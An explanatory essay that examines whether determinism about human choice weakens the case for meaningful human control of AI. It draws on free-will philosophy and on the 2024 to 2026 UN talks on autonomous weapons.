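# Does Determinism Undermine the Case for Meaningful Human Control of AI?

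## What is the argument from determinism against human control of AI?

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people, not machines, remain in control of and responsible for important decisions, with more than a formal role. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. One objection to the requirement, the determinism argument, draws on the much older dispute about free will. It holds that if genes, upbringing and physics settle what a person will choose, then human choices are already "programmed", and handing them to a computer program gives up nothing.

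Suppose an officer must approve or refuse a missile strike, and someone on the staff proposes that an AI system decide instead. A colleague objects that a human being should make such a choice. The proposer replies that the officer has no choice worth protecting, because the officer's temperament came from genes and childhood, the officer's judgement from training, and the pressures of the moment from circumstance. The proposer argues that these factors allow only one decision, just as a program's code and inputs allow only one output.

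Set out in steps, the reasoning is this:

1. Prior causes that the chooser did not choose fix every human choice.
2. A person has no more control over a choice fixed in this way than a program has over its output.
3. Human control of AI matters only for the sake of the kind of control that step 2 denies.
4. So delegating the decision to an AI system loses nothing.

The conclusion does not yet follow. An officer without free will might still recognise a school bus that the AI system mistakes for an army lorry, and in that case delegation loses a good deal. The argument therefore needs the unstated premise that the machine would decide equally well. Determinism does not support that premise, which only testing can establish, one kind of decision at a time. If the machine would decide better, that is a reason to delegate whether or not the officer has free will. Determinism is then relevant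 only as a reply to people who think delegation loses something besides good results. It also gives no reason to prefer the machine, because if steps 1 to 3 are true and the two decide equally well, returning the decision to the officer loses nothing either.

### Where the ideas come from

Many general readers will know the first half of the argument from the books of the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who summarizes modern biology as saying that organisms are algorithms. In *Homo Deus*, a talk at the Carnegie Council, Harari (2017) said that the source of authority has changed over time. In medieval Europe it was God, in the last two or three centuries it was human feelings and free choices, and now it is becoming data and the algorithms that process it. He argued that an algorithm can win people's trust without being perfect, as long as it does better than the average human, who makes terrible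 mistakes about what to study and whom to marry. Drivers already follow Google Maps against their own instincts, because trusting those instincts has left them stuck in traffic.

In *A Future Without Free Will*, a set of excerpts from the book *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*, Harari explains why the shift should come now. He argues that feelings were never free, but that following one's heart was still the best policy while no outsider could read them. In his account, enough biological knowledge, computing power and data will make it possible to "hack" human beings, and free will "likely will be exposed as a myth". Outsiders will then know more about a person, but the causes of the person's choices won't have changed. The determinism argument doesn't depend on what outsiders know, and would apply to the officer even if nobody could predict what the officer was going to do.

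Harari is also predicting and warning more than recommending. In the excerpts, he describes digital dictatorships and people so thoroughly manipulated that they must trust algorithms as a pilot with vertigo trusts the instruments. At the end of the Carnegie talk, he called these outcomes possibilities, "not forecasts", and told the audience that they could still do something about them. He would have no reason to warn people if he thought they lost nothing by delegating decisions to algorithms.

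In the earlier book *Sapiens*, Harari wrote that scientists increasingly attribute human behaviour to hormones, genes and synapses "rather than" to free will. In *Yuval Harari on Human Rights and Biology*, the philosopher Nick Zangwill objects to the phrase "rather than", arguing that biology may constitute a free choice instead of replacing it. If certain events in the officer's brain are the officer's weighing of the evidence, then tracing the decision to the brain does not show that the weighing had no effect. Zangwill holds that free will implies a style of deliberation in which people think of themselves as acting for reasons, and that whether humans deliberate this way is an empirical question. Part of the evidence that they do is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when they notice that their thoughts conflict, which would be hard to explain if they did not regard inconsistency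 as a fault. This seems a good answer to anyone who infers from "the brain did it" that "the person did not". It does not resolve the harder worry that the deliberation itself has causes, which the person did not choose.

The Stanford biologist Robert Sapolsky (2025) presses that worry in *In defense of our lives as biological machines*. He grants that people often choose consciously, foresee the result and act without coercion. A customer who wants chocolate ice cream can order it. But that desire was shaped by the smell in the shop a moment ago, the week's stress hormones, decades of experience, the genes for taste receptors and a culture that did or did not keep dairy animals. The customer controlled none of these. Sapolsky concludes that people can pursue their desires but cannot choose them. The same applies to the officer. Stress hormones make people more averse to risk, so a miserable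 day could affect the decision on the strike.

Sapolsky's biological machines generalise and sort situations into categories, as sea slugs and chimpanzees do, rather than storing a response for every input. They can also sometimes manage themselves. Sapolsky cites a 1974 experiment by the psychologist George Ainslie, in which 95 per cent of pigeons pecked a lever at once for a small food reward when waiting would have earned a larger one. When Ainslie added a second lever that disabled the first, 30 per cent of the birds used it. Sapolsky concludes that self-management requires no free will, and that a creature's history determines whether it is capable of it. The experiment also counts somewhat against the determinism argument, since it suggests that safeguards can be effective among creatures whose every action has a cause. Sapolsky's target is the kind of free will by which people judge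 and blame one another, and the essay contains no argument about human control of AI.

Writers on autonomous weapons come closer to the conclusion, but with different arguments. *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality* (MacIntosh, 2016) argues that deploying a robot is "not much different" from deploying a soldier, because in both cases a superior delegates a task to an agent whom the superior does not then directly control. Legal institutions already work in layers, and the lower layers carry out the decisions of the higher ones almost as a machine would. MacIntosh makes explicit the hidden premise that machines may take over such roles if they do the job at least as well as fallible humans. This comparison is based on roles and rules, so it would hold even if determinism were false.

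Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that bias, fear, anger and physical limits distort soldiers' decisions in combat. On this account, the clear-sighted human whom critics of autonomous weapons imagine does not exist. Heller expects machines to comply with the laws of war better than soldiers ever have. This psychological argument supports only the hidden premise, since an officer could be biased or clear-headed whether or not determinism is true. Heller also denies that an autonomous weapon decides anything, arguing that the decision is made by the people who set its targeting rules and that the weapon carries out their intentions. This fits poorly with step 2, which treats the human decider and the program alike.

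The full determinism argument is therefore a reconstruction. Harari and Sapolsky give versions of its opening steps, and MacIntosh and Heller reach conclusions close to its own, but none of the four argues from determinism to the claim that we lose nothing by delegating to AI.

Some scholars do hold the view that the argument attacks. Heller quotes one of them, Srđan Korać, who says the decision to kill must remain "exclusively an act of human free will". Two lawyers, Shany and Shereshevsky, make the fullest case of this kind in *Programmed to Obey* (2025). They accept for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons may be more precise and more law-abiding than soldiers. But the laws of war permit soldiers to attack legitimate targets without obliging them to, and Shany and Shereshevsky want to protect the freedom to hold fire. Their example comes from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish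 Civil War. Orwell had a half-dressed enemy soldier in view but did not shoot, partly because the man was holding up his trousers as he ran. They also quote the philosopher Alex Leveringhaus, who says that killer robots lack "the ability to do otherwise". They therefore define meaningful human control narrowly, as an operator's ability to intervene in the targeting decision while the weapon is engaging a target.

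The determinism argument has some force against Shany and Shereshevsky, who contrast the open-endedness of human decisions with the fixed outcomes of machines. If determinism is true, Orwell's past also fixed his decision to show mercy. Yet much of their case may survive without that contrast. Orwell spared the man with the trousers because he noticed something that no targeting rule mentions, and this remains true whatever caused him to notice it. Much depends on what "could have done otherwise" means, which philosophers dispute.

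### The positions on free will

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, including people's choices. *The Intercepted Self* (2025) illustrates it with a pendulum, whose position anyone can predict by solving the equations for gravity and air resistance. But a deterministic system can be impossible to predict if it is chaotic, because tiny differences at the start grow into large ones. Sapolsky appeals to chaos to deny that the Big Bang settled the future, but he can accept that chaotic systems can be deterministic and still keep his main point, that a person's choices result from a history the person did not control.

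*Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) adopts a standard definition of free will as the capacity of rational agents to choose a course of action from among various alternatives. Incompatibilism is the view that determinism rules out free will and responsibility. The best-known argument for it is the consequence argument, which Peter van Inwagen published in 1983. If determinism is true, whatever people do today follows from how the world was long ago, together with natural laws. Nobody now has any say over that distant past or those laws, so nobody has any say over what follows from them, including present acts. Getting from step 1 of the determinism argument to step 2 probably requires reasoning of this kind.

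Incompatibilists disagree about what to conclude. Libertarians, in a sense unrelated to the political doctrine, hold that people do have free will, so their free choices are not determined. Free will sceptics hold that no one has the free will needed to deserve blame or praise. As List reports their position, what we call a free choice is no more under our control than a reflex, which is very close to step 2. Compatibilists disagree with both groups and hold that people can have free will and be responsible even if determinism is true. Most compatibilists say this requires some capacity for control and a degree of ownership over one's actions.

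In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) report how many professional philosophers hold each view. They invited 7,685 philosophers to take a survey in autumn 2020, and 1,785 completed it.

| Position | Share who accept it or lean towards it | Bearing on the determinism argument |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibilism | 59.2% | Rejects step 2: a choice with prior causes can still be under the chooser's control |
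| Libertarianism | 18.8% | Rejects step 1: prior causes do not fix every choice |
| No free will | 11.2% | Lends support to step 2, and leaves step 3 open |
| Other answers | 11.4% | Varies |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100 per cent because respondents could endorse more than one view. PhilPapers' *Free will* (2020), the survey's page on the question, lists the remaining responses, including the 4.6 per cent who were undecided and the 2.5 per cent who thought the question too unclear to answer. Opinion had changed little since a 2009 survey. In comparable departments, support for compatibilism rose from 59.1 to 62.8 per cent, and denial of free will fell from 12.2 to 10.0 per cent.

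Fewer than a quarter of the philosophers replied, the questions came mostly from English-language traditions, and a majority can be wrong. Still, the figures show that the determinism argument starts from a minority view, since about one philosopher in nine denies free will. Its proponents therefore cannot present step 2 as a scientific finding that people reject only out of sentiment.

### Why chance does not rescue the officer

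On some interpretations of quantum mechanics, determinism is false because certain physical events have no sufficient cause. This alone does not defeat the argument, because chance does not give the chooser control. Suppose the officer's decision depends on a random event in a single nerve cell, with an even chance of approval or refusal. The officer has no more control over that event than over the officer's own genes. Similarly, a program does not gain control of its output when an engineer adds a random number generator to it. The proponent can therefore weaken step 1 to say that every choice results from causes the chooser did not choose, from chance, or from a mixture of the two, and the rest of the argument still follows.

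Sapolsky similarly argues that a moral compass based on randomness would be nothing to be proud of. Libertarians reply that an undetermined choice need not be random. The philosopher Mark Balaguer, whom Sapolsky is answering, locates free will in "torn" decisions, where two options seem equally good and nothing in the person's past determines which one they choose. Balaguer concedes that such decisions are rare. Sapolsky holds that they never occur, because biological influences below awareness always favour one option, and he challenges libertarians to show where an uncaused choice could fit among the known causes of behaviour. This challenge shifts the burden of proof more than it settles the question, since Sapolsky admits that biology does not explain everything about behaviour. But libertarians still have to explain how a choice can be undetermined and still be the officer's own, and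 physics alone will not explain that.

### What each step depends on

Step 2 raises three questions: whether people can control choices that their past determines, whether having causes is the same as having a programmer, and how much control a program can have. On the third, List argues that being mechanical does not by itself rule out free will in an AI system, just as being built from mindless cells does not rule it out in a person. If List is right, a person might have no more control than some programs and still have plenty. Whether an AI system that responds to reasons should be allowed to decide would then be a serious question, which also bears on the hidden premise.

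Whether step 3 is true depends on what human control is for. If control also serves purposes unrelated to ultimate freedom, such as safety, the step is false even if the sceptics are right about free will. It also matters whether human control is still worth having when no one deserves blame, what people can control once a machine makes the decisions, and what changes in practice after they delegate.

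Responsibility is one of those purposes. A responsibility gap arises when a machine causes harm and it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible for it. Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, and Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, both reconstruct the case for such gaps in order to reject it. Himmelreich disputes the assumption that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm. The determinism argument is a different objection. If steps 1 and 2 are enough to excuse the officer, then nobody was ever responsible for a strike that a human approved, and the AI system creates no new gap.

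## What is meaningful human control, and what is it for?

Step 3 of the determinism argument ties the whole value of human control to free will, so judging it requires knowing why people want human control. They give at least four reasons: to prevent wrongful deaths, to have someone who can answer for a decision, to respect the person the decision affects, and to be able to change course. People developed most of these reasons in the debate on autonomous weapons.

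### Why "meaningful"

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The group asked how much control a person must keep over each attack, rather than how much autonomy makes a weapon unacceptable. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) quotes the group's principle, which covered only the use of force by weapons.

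The word "meaningful" is there because a person can operate a weapon without deciding anything. In 2015 the American defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre described a weapon that fires only when a person presses a button, which the person does by reflex whenever a light goes on. If the officer in the missile strike sees only a light that means "target confirmed" and has three seconds to respond, the strike requires the officer to act but not to use any judgement.

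Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven list further ways in which an operator can have control that isn't meaningful. An operator may be able to influence one part of a system but not the part that matters more morally. An operator may also have access to every control but be too exhausted to respond well, or may misunderstand what the machine can do. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots likewise treats an adequate understanding of a weapon's effects in the setting where it will operate as a key component of meaningful control.

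None of this amounts to a definition, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider that a serious problem, because lawmakers and engineers cannot derive rules from a phrase whose meaning is unclear. The proposals they review differ widely. Roorda thinks that NATO's existing procedures for planning attacks and choosing weapons can secure enough control, while O'Connell and Asaro insist that an operator must make a decision close in time to each individual attack. A commander who chose the weapon, area and type of target the evening before might have meaningful control on Roorda's view but would lack it on theirs. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer their own account, in which the system must respond to the relevant human reasons and the outcome must be traceable to someone who understood the system. They base it on a compatibilist theory of responsibility, so at least one leading account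 of meaningful human control does not assume that human choices are free of prior causes.

### Fewer wrongful killings

The laws of war require attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians, keep civilian harm in proportion to the military gain, and use force only when necessary. Many critics doubt that robots of the near future can make these judgements, and expect that delegating them would lead to more crimes and mistakes. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues that the user of an autonomous weapon will probably not know whom or what it will strike, or when and where. It thinks AI makes this problem much worse, especially "non-deterministic AI", which can respond differently to the same input.

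A reliable link between input and output helps make it possible for the person in charge of a weapon to control it. This is in tension with the determinism argument, whose proponent treats a fixed output as a sign that the thing producing it has no control.

The main objection comes from the American roboticist Ronald Arkin, who has argued since the late 2000s that machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot has no life to protect, so it can hold its fire until the target is certain, while a frightened soldier might shoot first. It feels no anger or desire for revenge. It could also combine reports from many sensors faster than a person can, and record the crimes of the soldiers beside it. Arkin compares robots with how people actually behave in battle, which is often badly. He does not claim that existing robots meet this standard, and he has supported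 a moratorium until they do. Some governments make a related claim. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* provides a transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, at which the Russian delegate saw "big advantages" in autonomous weapons from the standpoint of humanitarian law.

The ICRC replies that promoters of new weapons often promise more precision and less suffering, but that today's most technologically sophisticated wars have brought widespread devastation instead. According to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), the UN attributes 80 per cent of this year's civilian deaths in Sudan to drones. This evidence is a good reason to distrust the promoters, but it does not refute Arkin, because people still control those drones, if only remotely.

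Preventing wrongful deaths therefore justifies human control only while people, or people working with machines, make fewer fatal errors than machines alone, and Arkin expects that to change.

### Someone who can answer for the decision

Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told NPR that nobody can hold a machine accountable for breaking the law, and that the commander remains responsible for making sure an attack is lawful. Stop Killer Robots (2026) told a UN meeting in March that meaningful accountability is possible only if humans have meaningful control over the weapon.

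The law could hold someone accountable for harm they did not control. Owners and manufacturers often have to pay for damage that they neither intended nor foresaw, and a state could make commanders answer in the same way for whatever their weapons do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that this works for compensation, but they point out that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Convicting a commander who lacked these would be unfair, and prosecutors would struggle to win such cases. Philosophers disagree about whether autonomous weapons leave a responsibility gap of this kind.

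The determinism argument is stronger here, since a free will sceptic denies that a commander deserves blame even for a strike the commander planned and understood. But people who want someone to answer for a strike want a person who can explain to investigators and bereaved families why it took place, and whose account can reveal what went wrong, not just a person to punish. A commander can do this only with some understanding of the decision, and the sceptic has given no reason to think that commanders lack it.

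### Respect for the victim

Some opponents of autonomous weapons would object even if Arkin were right. They think it is wrong in itself to let a machine control whether a human being lives or dies, however advanced the machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven attribute this view to the Holy See, among others. *Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant, and should be banned* quotes a report by UN Secretary-General António Guterres in which he calls the autonomous targeting of humans by machines "a moral line that must not be crossed". Hinds likewise speaks of a moral red line and says better technology cannot remove the problem.

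Defenders of this view often put it in terms of dignity. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the UN, argued that a machine reduces the people it targets to objects. In his view, it cannot understand what it is taking from them, and its victims have no one whose humanity they could appeal to.

The usual reply to the objection from dignity is that killing with older weapons is no more respectful. An artillery shell has no awareness of the people it lands on, yet few people think artillery wrong in itself. A soldier who kills out of hatred hardly honours the victim's dignity either. And if an autonomous weapon would kill fewer civilians, refusing to use it means that some of them die for the sake of a more dignified procedure, which they might not have chosen. Defenders of the objection can answer that a gunner aimed the shell at something, while an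 autonomous weapon may strike a person about whom nobody has decided anything. This answer is weaker for the bombardment of a whole district, where the gunner has not considered the individual residents. The objection seems strongest against machines that pick out human beings by matching them to a profile. The ICRC takes a similar position, proposing to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly, along with unpredictable ones, but only to restrict the rest.

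Hinds described the ethical problem as life-and-death decisions "determined by programming, determined by an algorithm". The proponent of the determinism argument will reply that genes and upbringing determine the officer's decision as well. That reply would succeed if the problem were that the decision has prior causes. But Heyns's objection is about whether anyone involved understands that a person is about to die, and the officer can understand this whatever made him who he is. Orwell plainly understood it when he chose not to shoot the man with the trousers. If a machine could one day understand it too, part of the objection from dignity would no longer apply.

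### The power to change course

While a weapon is in the air, a truce may begin, civilians may walk into the area, or an enemy unit may surrender. People who want human control often want somebody to have both the authority and the practical means to call off an attack that no longer makes sense. Shany and Shereshevsky have this in mind when they tie control to intervention during the engagement. The ICRC would pursue the same aim partly through limits set in advance. States would restrict an autonomous weapon's types of target, the area and length of its operation, and the situations and scale of its use. These limits would give a commander's assessment of the situation less time to go out of date.

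Speed is the main difficulty. A crew defending a ship against several incoming missiles may have no time to approve each shot, and an army that insists on approval could lose to one that does not. Supervisors also tend to defer to machines, so they may have the power to intervene but never use it. Limiting where and for how long a weapon may operate avoids some of these problems by moving the human decision to before the launch. But if a weapon is authorized to operate for an hour and has no working radio link, nobody can order it to stop during that hour.

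The same concern applies to whole societies, because a government that waits may lose the option of refusing autonomous weapons. The ICRC warns that the risks will be much harder to contain once armies have deployed these weapons widely, and it cites blinding lasers, which states prohibited before their use had spread. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organisation, told NPR that some autonomous weapons are easy to buy or even build, for criminal groups as well as states.

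Stopping the weapon depends on somebody noticing the change, the order reaching the weapon in time, and the weapon obeying it. None of this depends on whether the decision to stop has prior causes.

These four aims can conflict. If a machine identified targets more accurately than its operator, requiring the operator to approve every strike might ensure that someone is answerable and has a chance to intervene, but it might also lead to more civilian deaths. How much control is "meaningful" depends partly on which aim a speaker puts first, which may be one reason governments have struggled to agree on wording.

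### "Control" or "judgment"

The United States has long preferred a different phrase. A Pentagon directive, first issued in 2012, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". "Appropriate" allows the level to vary with the weapon and the situation, and a commander can exercise judgement long before the weapon fires. Vignard, whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote, prefers "control" because "judgment" is more passive, and "meaningful" because it draws attention to the quality of the control. Someone who thinks carefully about a strike but cannot stop it exercises judgement without control. But judgement matters too, because a person who presses a button when a light goes on has a kind of control and exercises no judgement.

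States argued over these words in a group of governmental experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular types of weapon. The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the group, which met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026. Its working draft of December 2025, the *Rolling Text* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), contained the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Before the final session, the ICRC (2026) supported a paragraph requiring human judgement and control and giving practical guidance on how to exercise them, and Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep it.

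The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. By then the phrase had become "control and human judgment", according to the United Nations transcript of the last day. The new phrase omits "meaningful", and "human" now qualifies only the judgement. Delegations have since read it differently. Italy's delegate spoke of "human judgment and control", exercised directly or indirectly. The US delegate welcomed the paragraphs on control and human judgement as a critical advance that explains how the two concepts relate. Turkey said for the record that the phrase creates no legal standard beyond existing law and does not require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Panama regretted the loss of guidance on applying human judgement and control in practice, and of any mention of ethical considerations.

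Other parts of the report also shrank. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from earlier that week, includes in den Bosch's explanation of why he deleted a whole paragraph, which Austria said dealt with manufacturing among other things. Some delegations would not accept the word "shall", which sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. Austria later complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls the result "significantly watered down", though it notes that a record number of states now support negotiations on binding rules.

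The group did agree on which weapons it was discussing. In den Bosch explained that the description covers a weapon based on what it can do, whatever its designers intended. If the people planning an attack pick out a particular enemy formation, they have chosen a specific group of targets. If they give the weapon only a category, and the weapon determines which members of that category to attack, it falls within the description. This places the boundary roughly where humans stop choosing the target, which is also where most of the arguments for human control begin to apply.

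### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The treaty's parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do with the report. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that seven of them, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, had proposed negotiations on a set of rules. The ICRC wanted states to draft binding rules within a year. Its appeal of 18 November, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), used the older phrase, calling on states to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force". In *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, the Lausanne law professor Ziegler (2026) quotes Swissinfo, which counted nearly 100 countries in favour of negotiating a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons.

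The United States and Russia opposed that course. The United States proposed five years of discussion about voluntary guidelines. In September its delegate had asked for more work on how existing law applies, and for voluntary exchanges between states about their practice. Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda. In September it had argued that existing law applies in full and that nobody had made a convincing case for new restrictions. It called human control an important means of complying with the law, but wanted each state to choose the form that control takes.

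The conference decides by consensus, so any state could block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that at about two in the morning on the last night, the draft still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that favours a treaty, but the Associated Press and NPR also describe a compromise much weaker than the majority wanted.

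The parties gave themselves until 2028 to work out an instrument by consensus, and left open whether it will be binding. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, called the decision a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the decision and renewed its appeal for a binding treaty. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called it a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that one could see the glass as half empty.

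The governments that resisted a treaty objected to rules that would let others define human control for them. They did not argue that human control is worthless. Russia endorsed it, and the United States welcomed the experts' paragraphs about it. A proponent of the determinism argument therefore disagrees with both camps in Geneva.

### Beyond weapons

The demand for human control now extends to AI in general. On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand*, in which the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His main worry was that humans could lose the power to change course, because AI might be near a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks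 and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

The AI company Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use the company's model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The US government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026) reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.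 Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear its case. The phrase "human control" does not settle this kind of dispute, because the company and the government are both made up of people, and each wanted a say over what the model may do.

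## Can people be in control if their choices are determined?

Both sides in Geneva, and both sides in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, assumed that people can control what they do. The determinism argument challenges that assumption. According to its step 2, people have no more control over their choices than a program has over its output. The best support for this step comes from two arguments in the philosophy of free will. The consequence argument starts from the fact that nobody can change the past or the laws of nature. Galen Strawson argues instead from the fact that nobody chooses their character from scratch.

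### The consequence argument

Van Inwagen's book *An Essay on Free Will* contains the best-known formal version of the consequence argument. As *No Easy Compatibilism* explains, it uses a symbol, N. "Np" means that p is true and that no one has, or ever had, any choice about it. Two rules govern the symbol:

- **Alpha:** if p is logically necessary (□p), then no one has a choice about p (Np).
- **Beta:** if no one has a choice about p (Np), and no one has a choice about the fact that if p then q (N(p ⊃ q)), then no one has a choice about q (Nq).

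Under Beta, also called the transfer principle, powerlessness over a fact transfers to its consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) illustrates this with a game of poker. Jim holds two pairs. He can do nothing about Sam drawing a straight flush, or about the rule that a straight flush beats two pairs, so he can do nothing about losing the hand.

Let P be a complete description of the world at some moment before humans existed, L the laws of nature, and Q the true statement that the officer approves the strike.

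1. □((P & L) ⊃ Q). If determinism is true, the past and the laws together guarantee the approval.
2. □(P ⊃ (L ⊃ Q)). This is line 1 rearranged.
3. N(P ⊃ (L ⊃ Q)). This follows from line 2 by Alpha.
4. NP. No one has a choice about the remote past.
5. N(L ⊃ Q). This follows from lines 3 and 4 by Beta.
6. NL. No one has a choice about the laws of nature.
7. NQ. By Beta, lines 5 and 6 imply that no one, the officer included, has a choice about the approval.

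Any other human action could replace Q. The argument has no premise about genes, hormones or brains, so no revision of the biology Sapolsky relies on would undermine it.

Someone who accepts determinism and still thinks the officer had a choice must reject Alpha, Beta, line 4 or line 6. Beta turned out to have a flaw. In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson published a counterexample about a coin that nobody tosses. Nobody could have ensured that it landed heads, and nobody could have ensured tails. Alpha and Beta together imply that nobody had a choice about its landing neither heads nor tails, yet anyone nearby could have tossed it. Van Inwagen revised the argument in response, and *How to Make Beta Better* argues that the revised version is logically valid. Compatibilists therefore have more to gain from attacking the premises.

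Some of them reject line 4. They say that the officer was able to refuse, and that if he had refused, the past would have been slightly different. This doesn't mean he had the power to change the past. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares it to someone saying that they would have to be much richer to be dancing on the Riviera today. The speaker would have needed the money beforehand to get there, and would not have become rich by dancing. The American philosopher David Lewis made a similar reply to line 6: if the officer had refused, some law of nature would have been different, though the officer would not have broken any law.

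These replies are coherent, but they are hard to reconcile with the ordinary belief that the past limits what people can do now. A general whose army burned its last fuel yesterday cannot advance today, even if it is true that if he did advance, there would have been fuel. The replies will probably satisfy only people who already believe that the officer could have refused.

### Nobody makes their own character

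The philosopher Galen Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming determinism. When the officer acts for a reason, what he does depends on his values, preferences and ideals. To be ultimately responsible for the decision, he must therefore be ultimately responsible for having those traits, at least in some crucial respects. He would need to have consciously chosen them and succeeded in acquiring them. But nobody can choose without some values to guide the choice, so he would also need to have chosen those earlier values, using still earlier ones, and so on. No one can complete an infinite series of such choices, so no one is ultimately responsible for anything.

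Strawson grants that people can change. An officer who knows that he is rash may train himself to be patient. But heredity and experience explain why he wanted to be more patient, and why the training worked on him when it might have failed on someone else. Random influences don't make him responsible for the change either, since he is no more responsible for them than for his heredity and experience.

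This reasoning is hard to fault if it is applied only to the kind of responsibility Strawson has in mind. He defines that kind using the story of heaven and hell. If people had it, it would make sense to suppose that eternal torment or eternal bliss could be a just return for what they did. According to Strawson, many compatibilists cheerfully admit that nobody has this kind of responsibility, and they set it aside because nothing real could have it. He replies that it is what most people mean by moral responsibility.

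Even if Strawson is right about that, step 2 does not follow, because step 2 is about control. A pilot did not create her own talent or wish to fly, but she still has more control over the aircraft than the passengers do. If control required people to have created themselves, nothing could be in control of anything, and the term would be useless in engineering.

### The libertarian answer

Libertarians accept the consequence argument and conclude that determinism must be false. Strawson discusses one of them, the American philosopher Robert Kane, who locates free will in difficult choices, typically between a moral duty and a conflicting desire. Suppose the officer suspects there are civilians in the vehicle but badly wants to please an impatient commander. On Kane's account, he makes an effort of will, and its outcome is undetermined. His character explains why he is torn but does not settle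 what he will do. His choice then helps shape his later character. Kane concludes that people can be ultimately responsible for their characters, and so for the many later decisions that follow from character without a struggle.

Critics object that this makes the decision a matter of luck. Two officers could be alike in every respect up to the moment of choice, including their memories and effort of will, and yet one refuses while the other approves. Nothing about either of them would explain the difference. Strawson asks why someone whose partly random efforts turn out admirably is not "merely lucky". Van Inwagen takes the worry seriously, though he is a libertarian. Peped's *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* (2012) quotes a passage from van Inwagen's book that sets out what he calls the *Mind* argument, after the journal that often published it. The argument is that an act that occurs by chance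 cannot be under the agent's control.

In later work Kane answered with the example of a man who swings his arm at a glass table, where it may be undetermined whether the glass will break. If it does, the man broke it, and he cannot excuse himself by saying that it might have held, because he was trying to break it. In the same way, the torn officer is trying both to protect the civilians and to carry out the mission. Whichever effort succeeds, he has done something he was trying to do, for his own reasons. Another libertarian, Timothy O'Connor, holds that the person causes the decision directly, and that no event inside the person determines it.

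Kane's example shows that chance doesn't always rule out responsibility. It is weaker evidence that chance adds anything, since a man who was certain to break the table would have had at least as much control over breaking it. O'Connor's view has a similar problem, because nothing about the person explains why they caused an approval when they could equally have caused a refusal.

If the libertarians are right, step 1 is false and people have a power that machines may lack. An ordinary program makes no effort of will and does not settle anything that its code and inputs left open. Delegating decisions to it would then mean losing choices that are truly up to someone. On Kane's account, we would directly lose such choices mainly in agonizing cases, though routine approvals would also no longer express a character that the officer had helped to make. But it would be risky to base the demand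 for human control on this power alone. Strawson points out that nobody can show that determinism is false, so on the libertarian view nobody could know whether any human being is ever responsible. A government could not check whether its officers had the power that was supposed to justify putting them in charge.

### What the officer could have done

Compatibilists once had a simple answer to the consequence argument. They said that "the officer could have refused" means only that he would have refused if he had wanted to, which can be true even if determinism is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a case that refutes this analysis. Danielle has a condition that makes her incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. Her father, who doesn't know this, offers her a blond puppy or a black one, and she happily picks the black one. She would have picked up the blond puppy if she had wanted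 it, so the analysis implies that she could have. But she was not able to choose it in any relevant sense, because she could not have wanted it.

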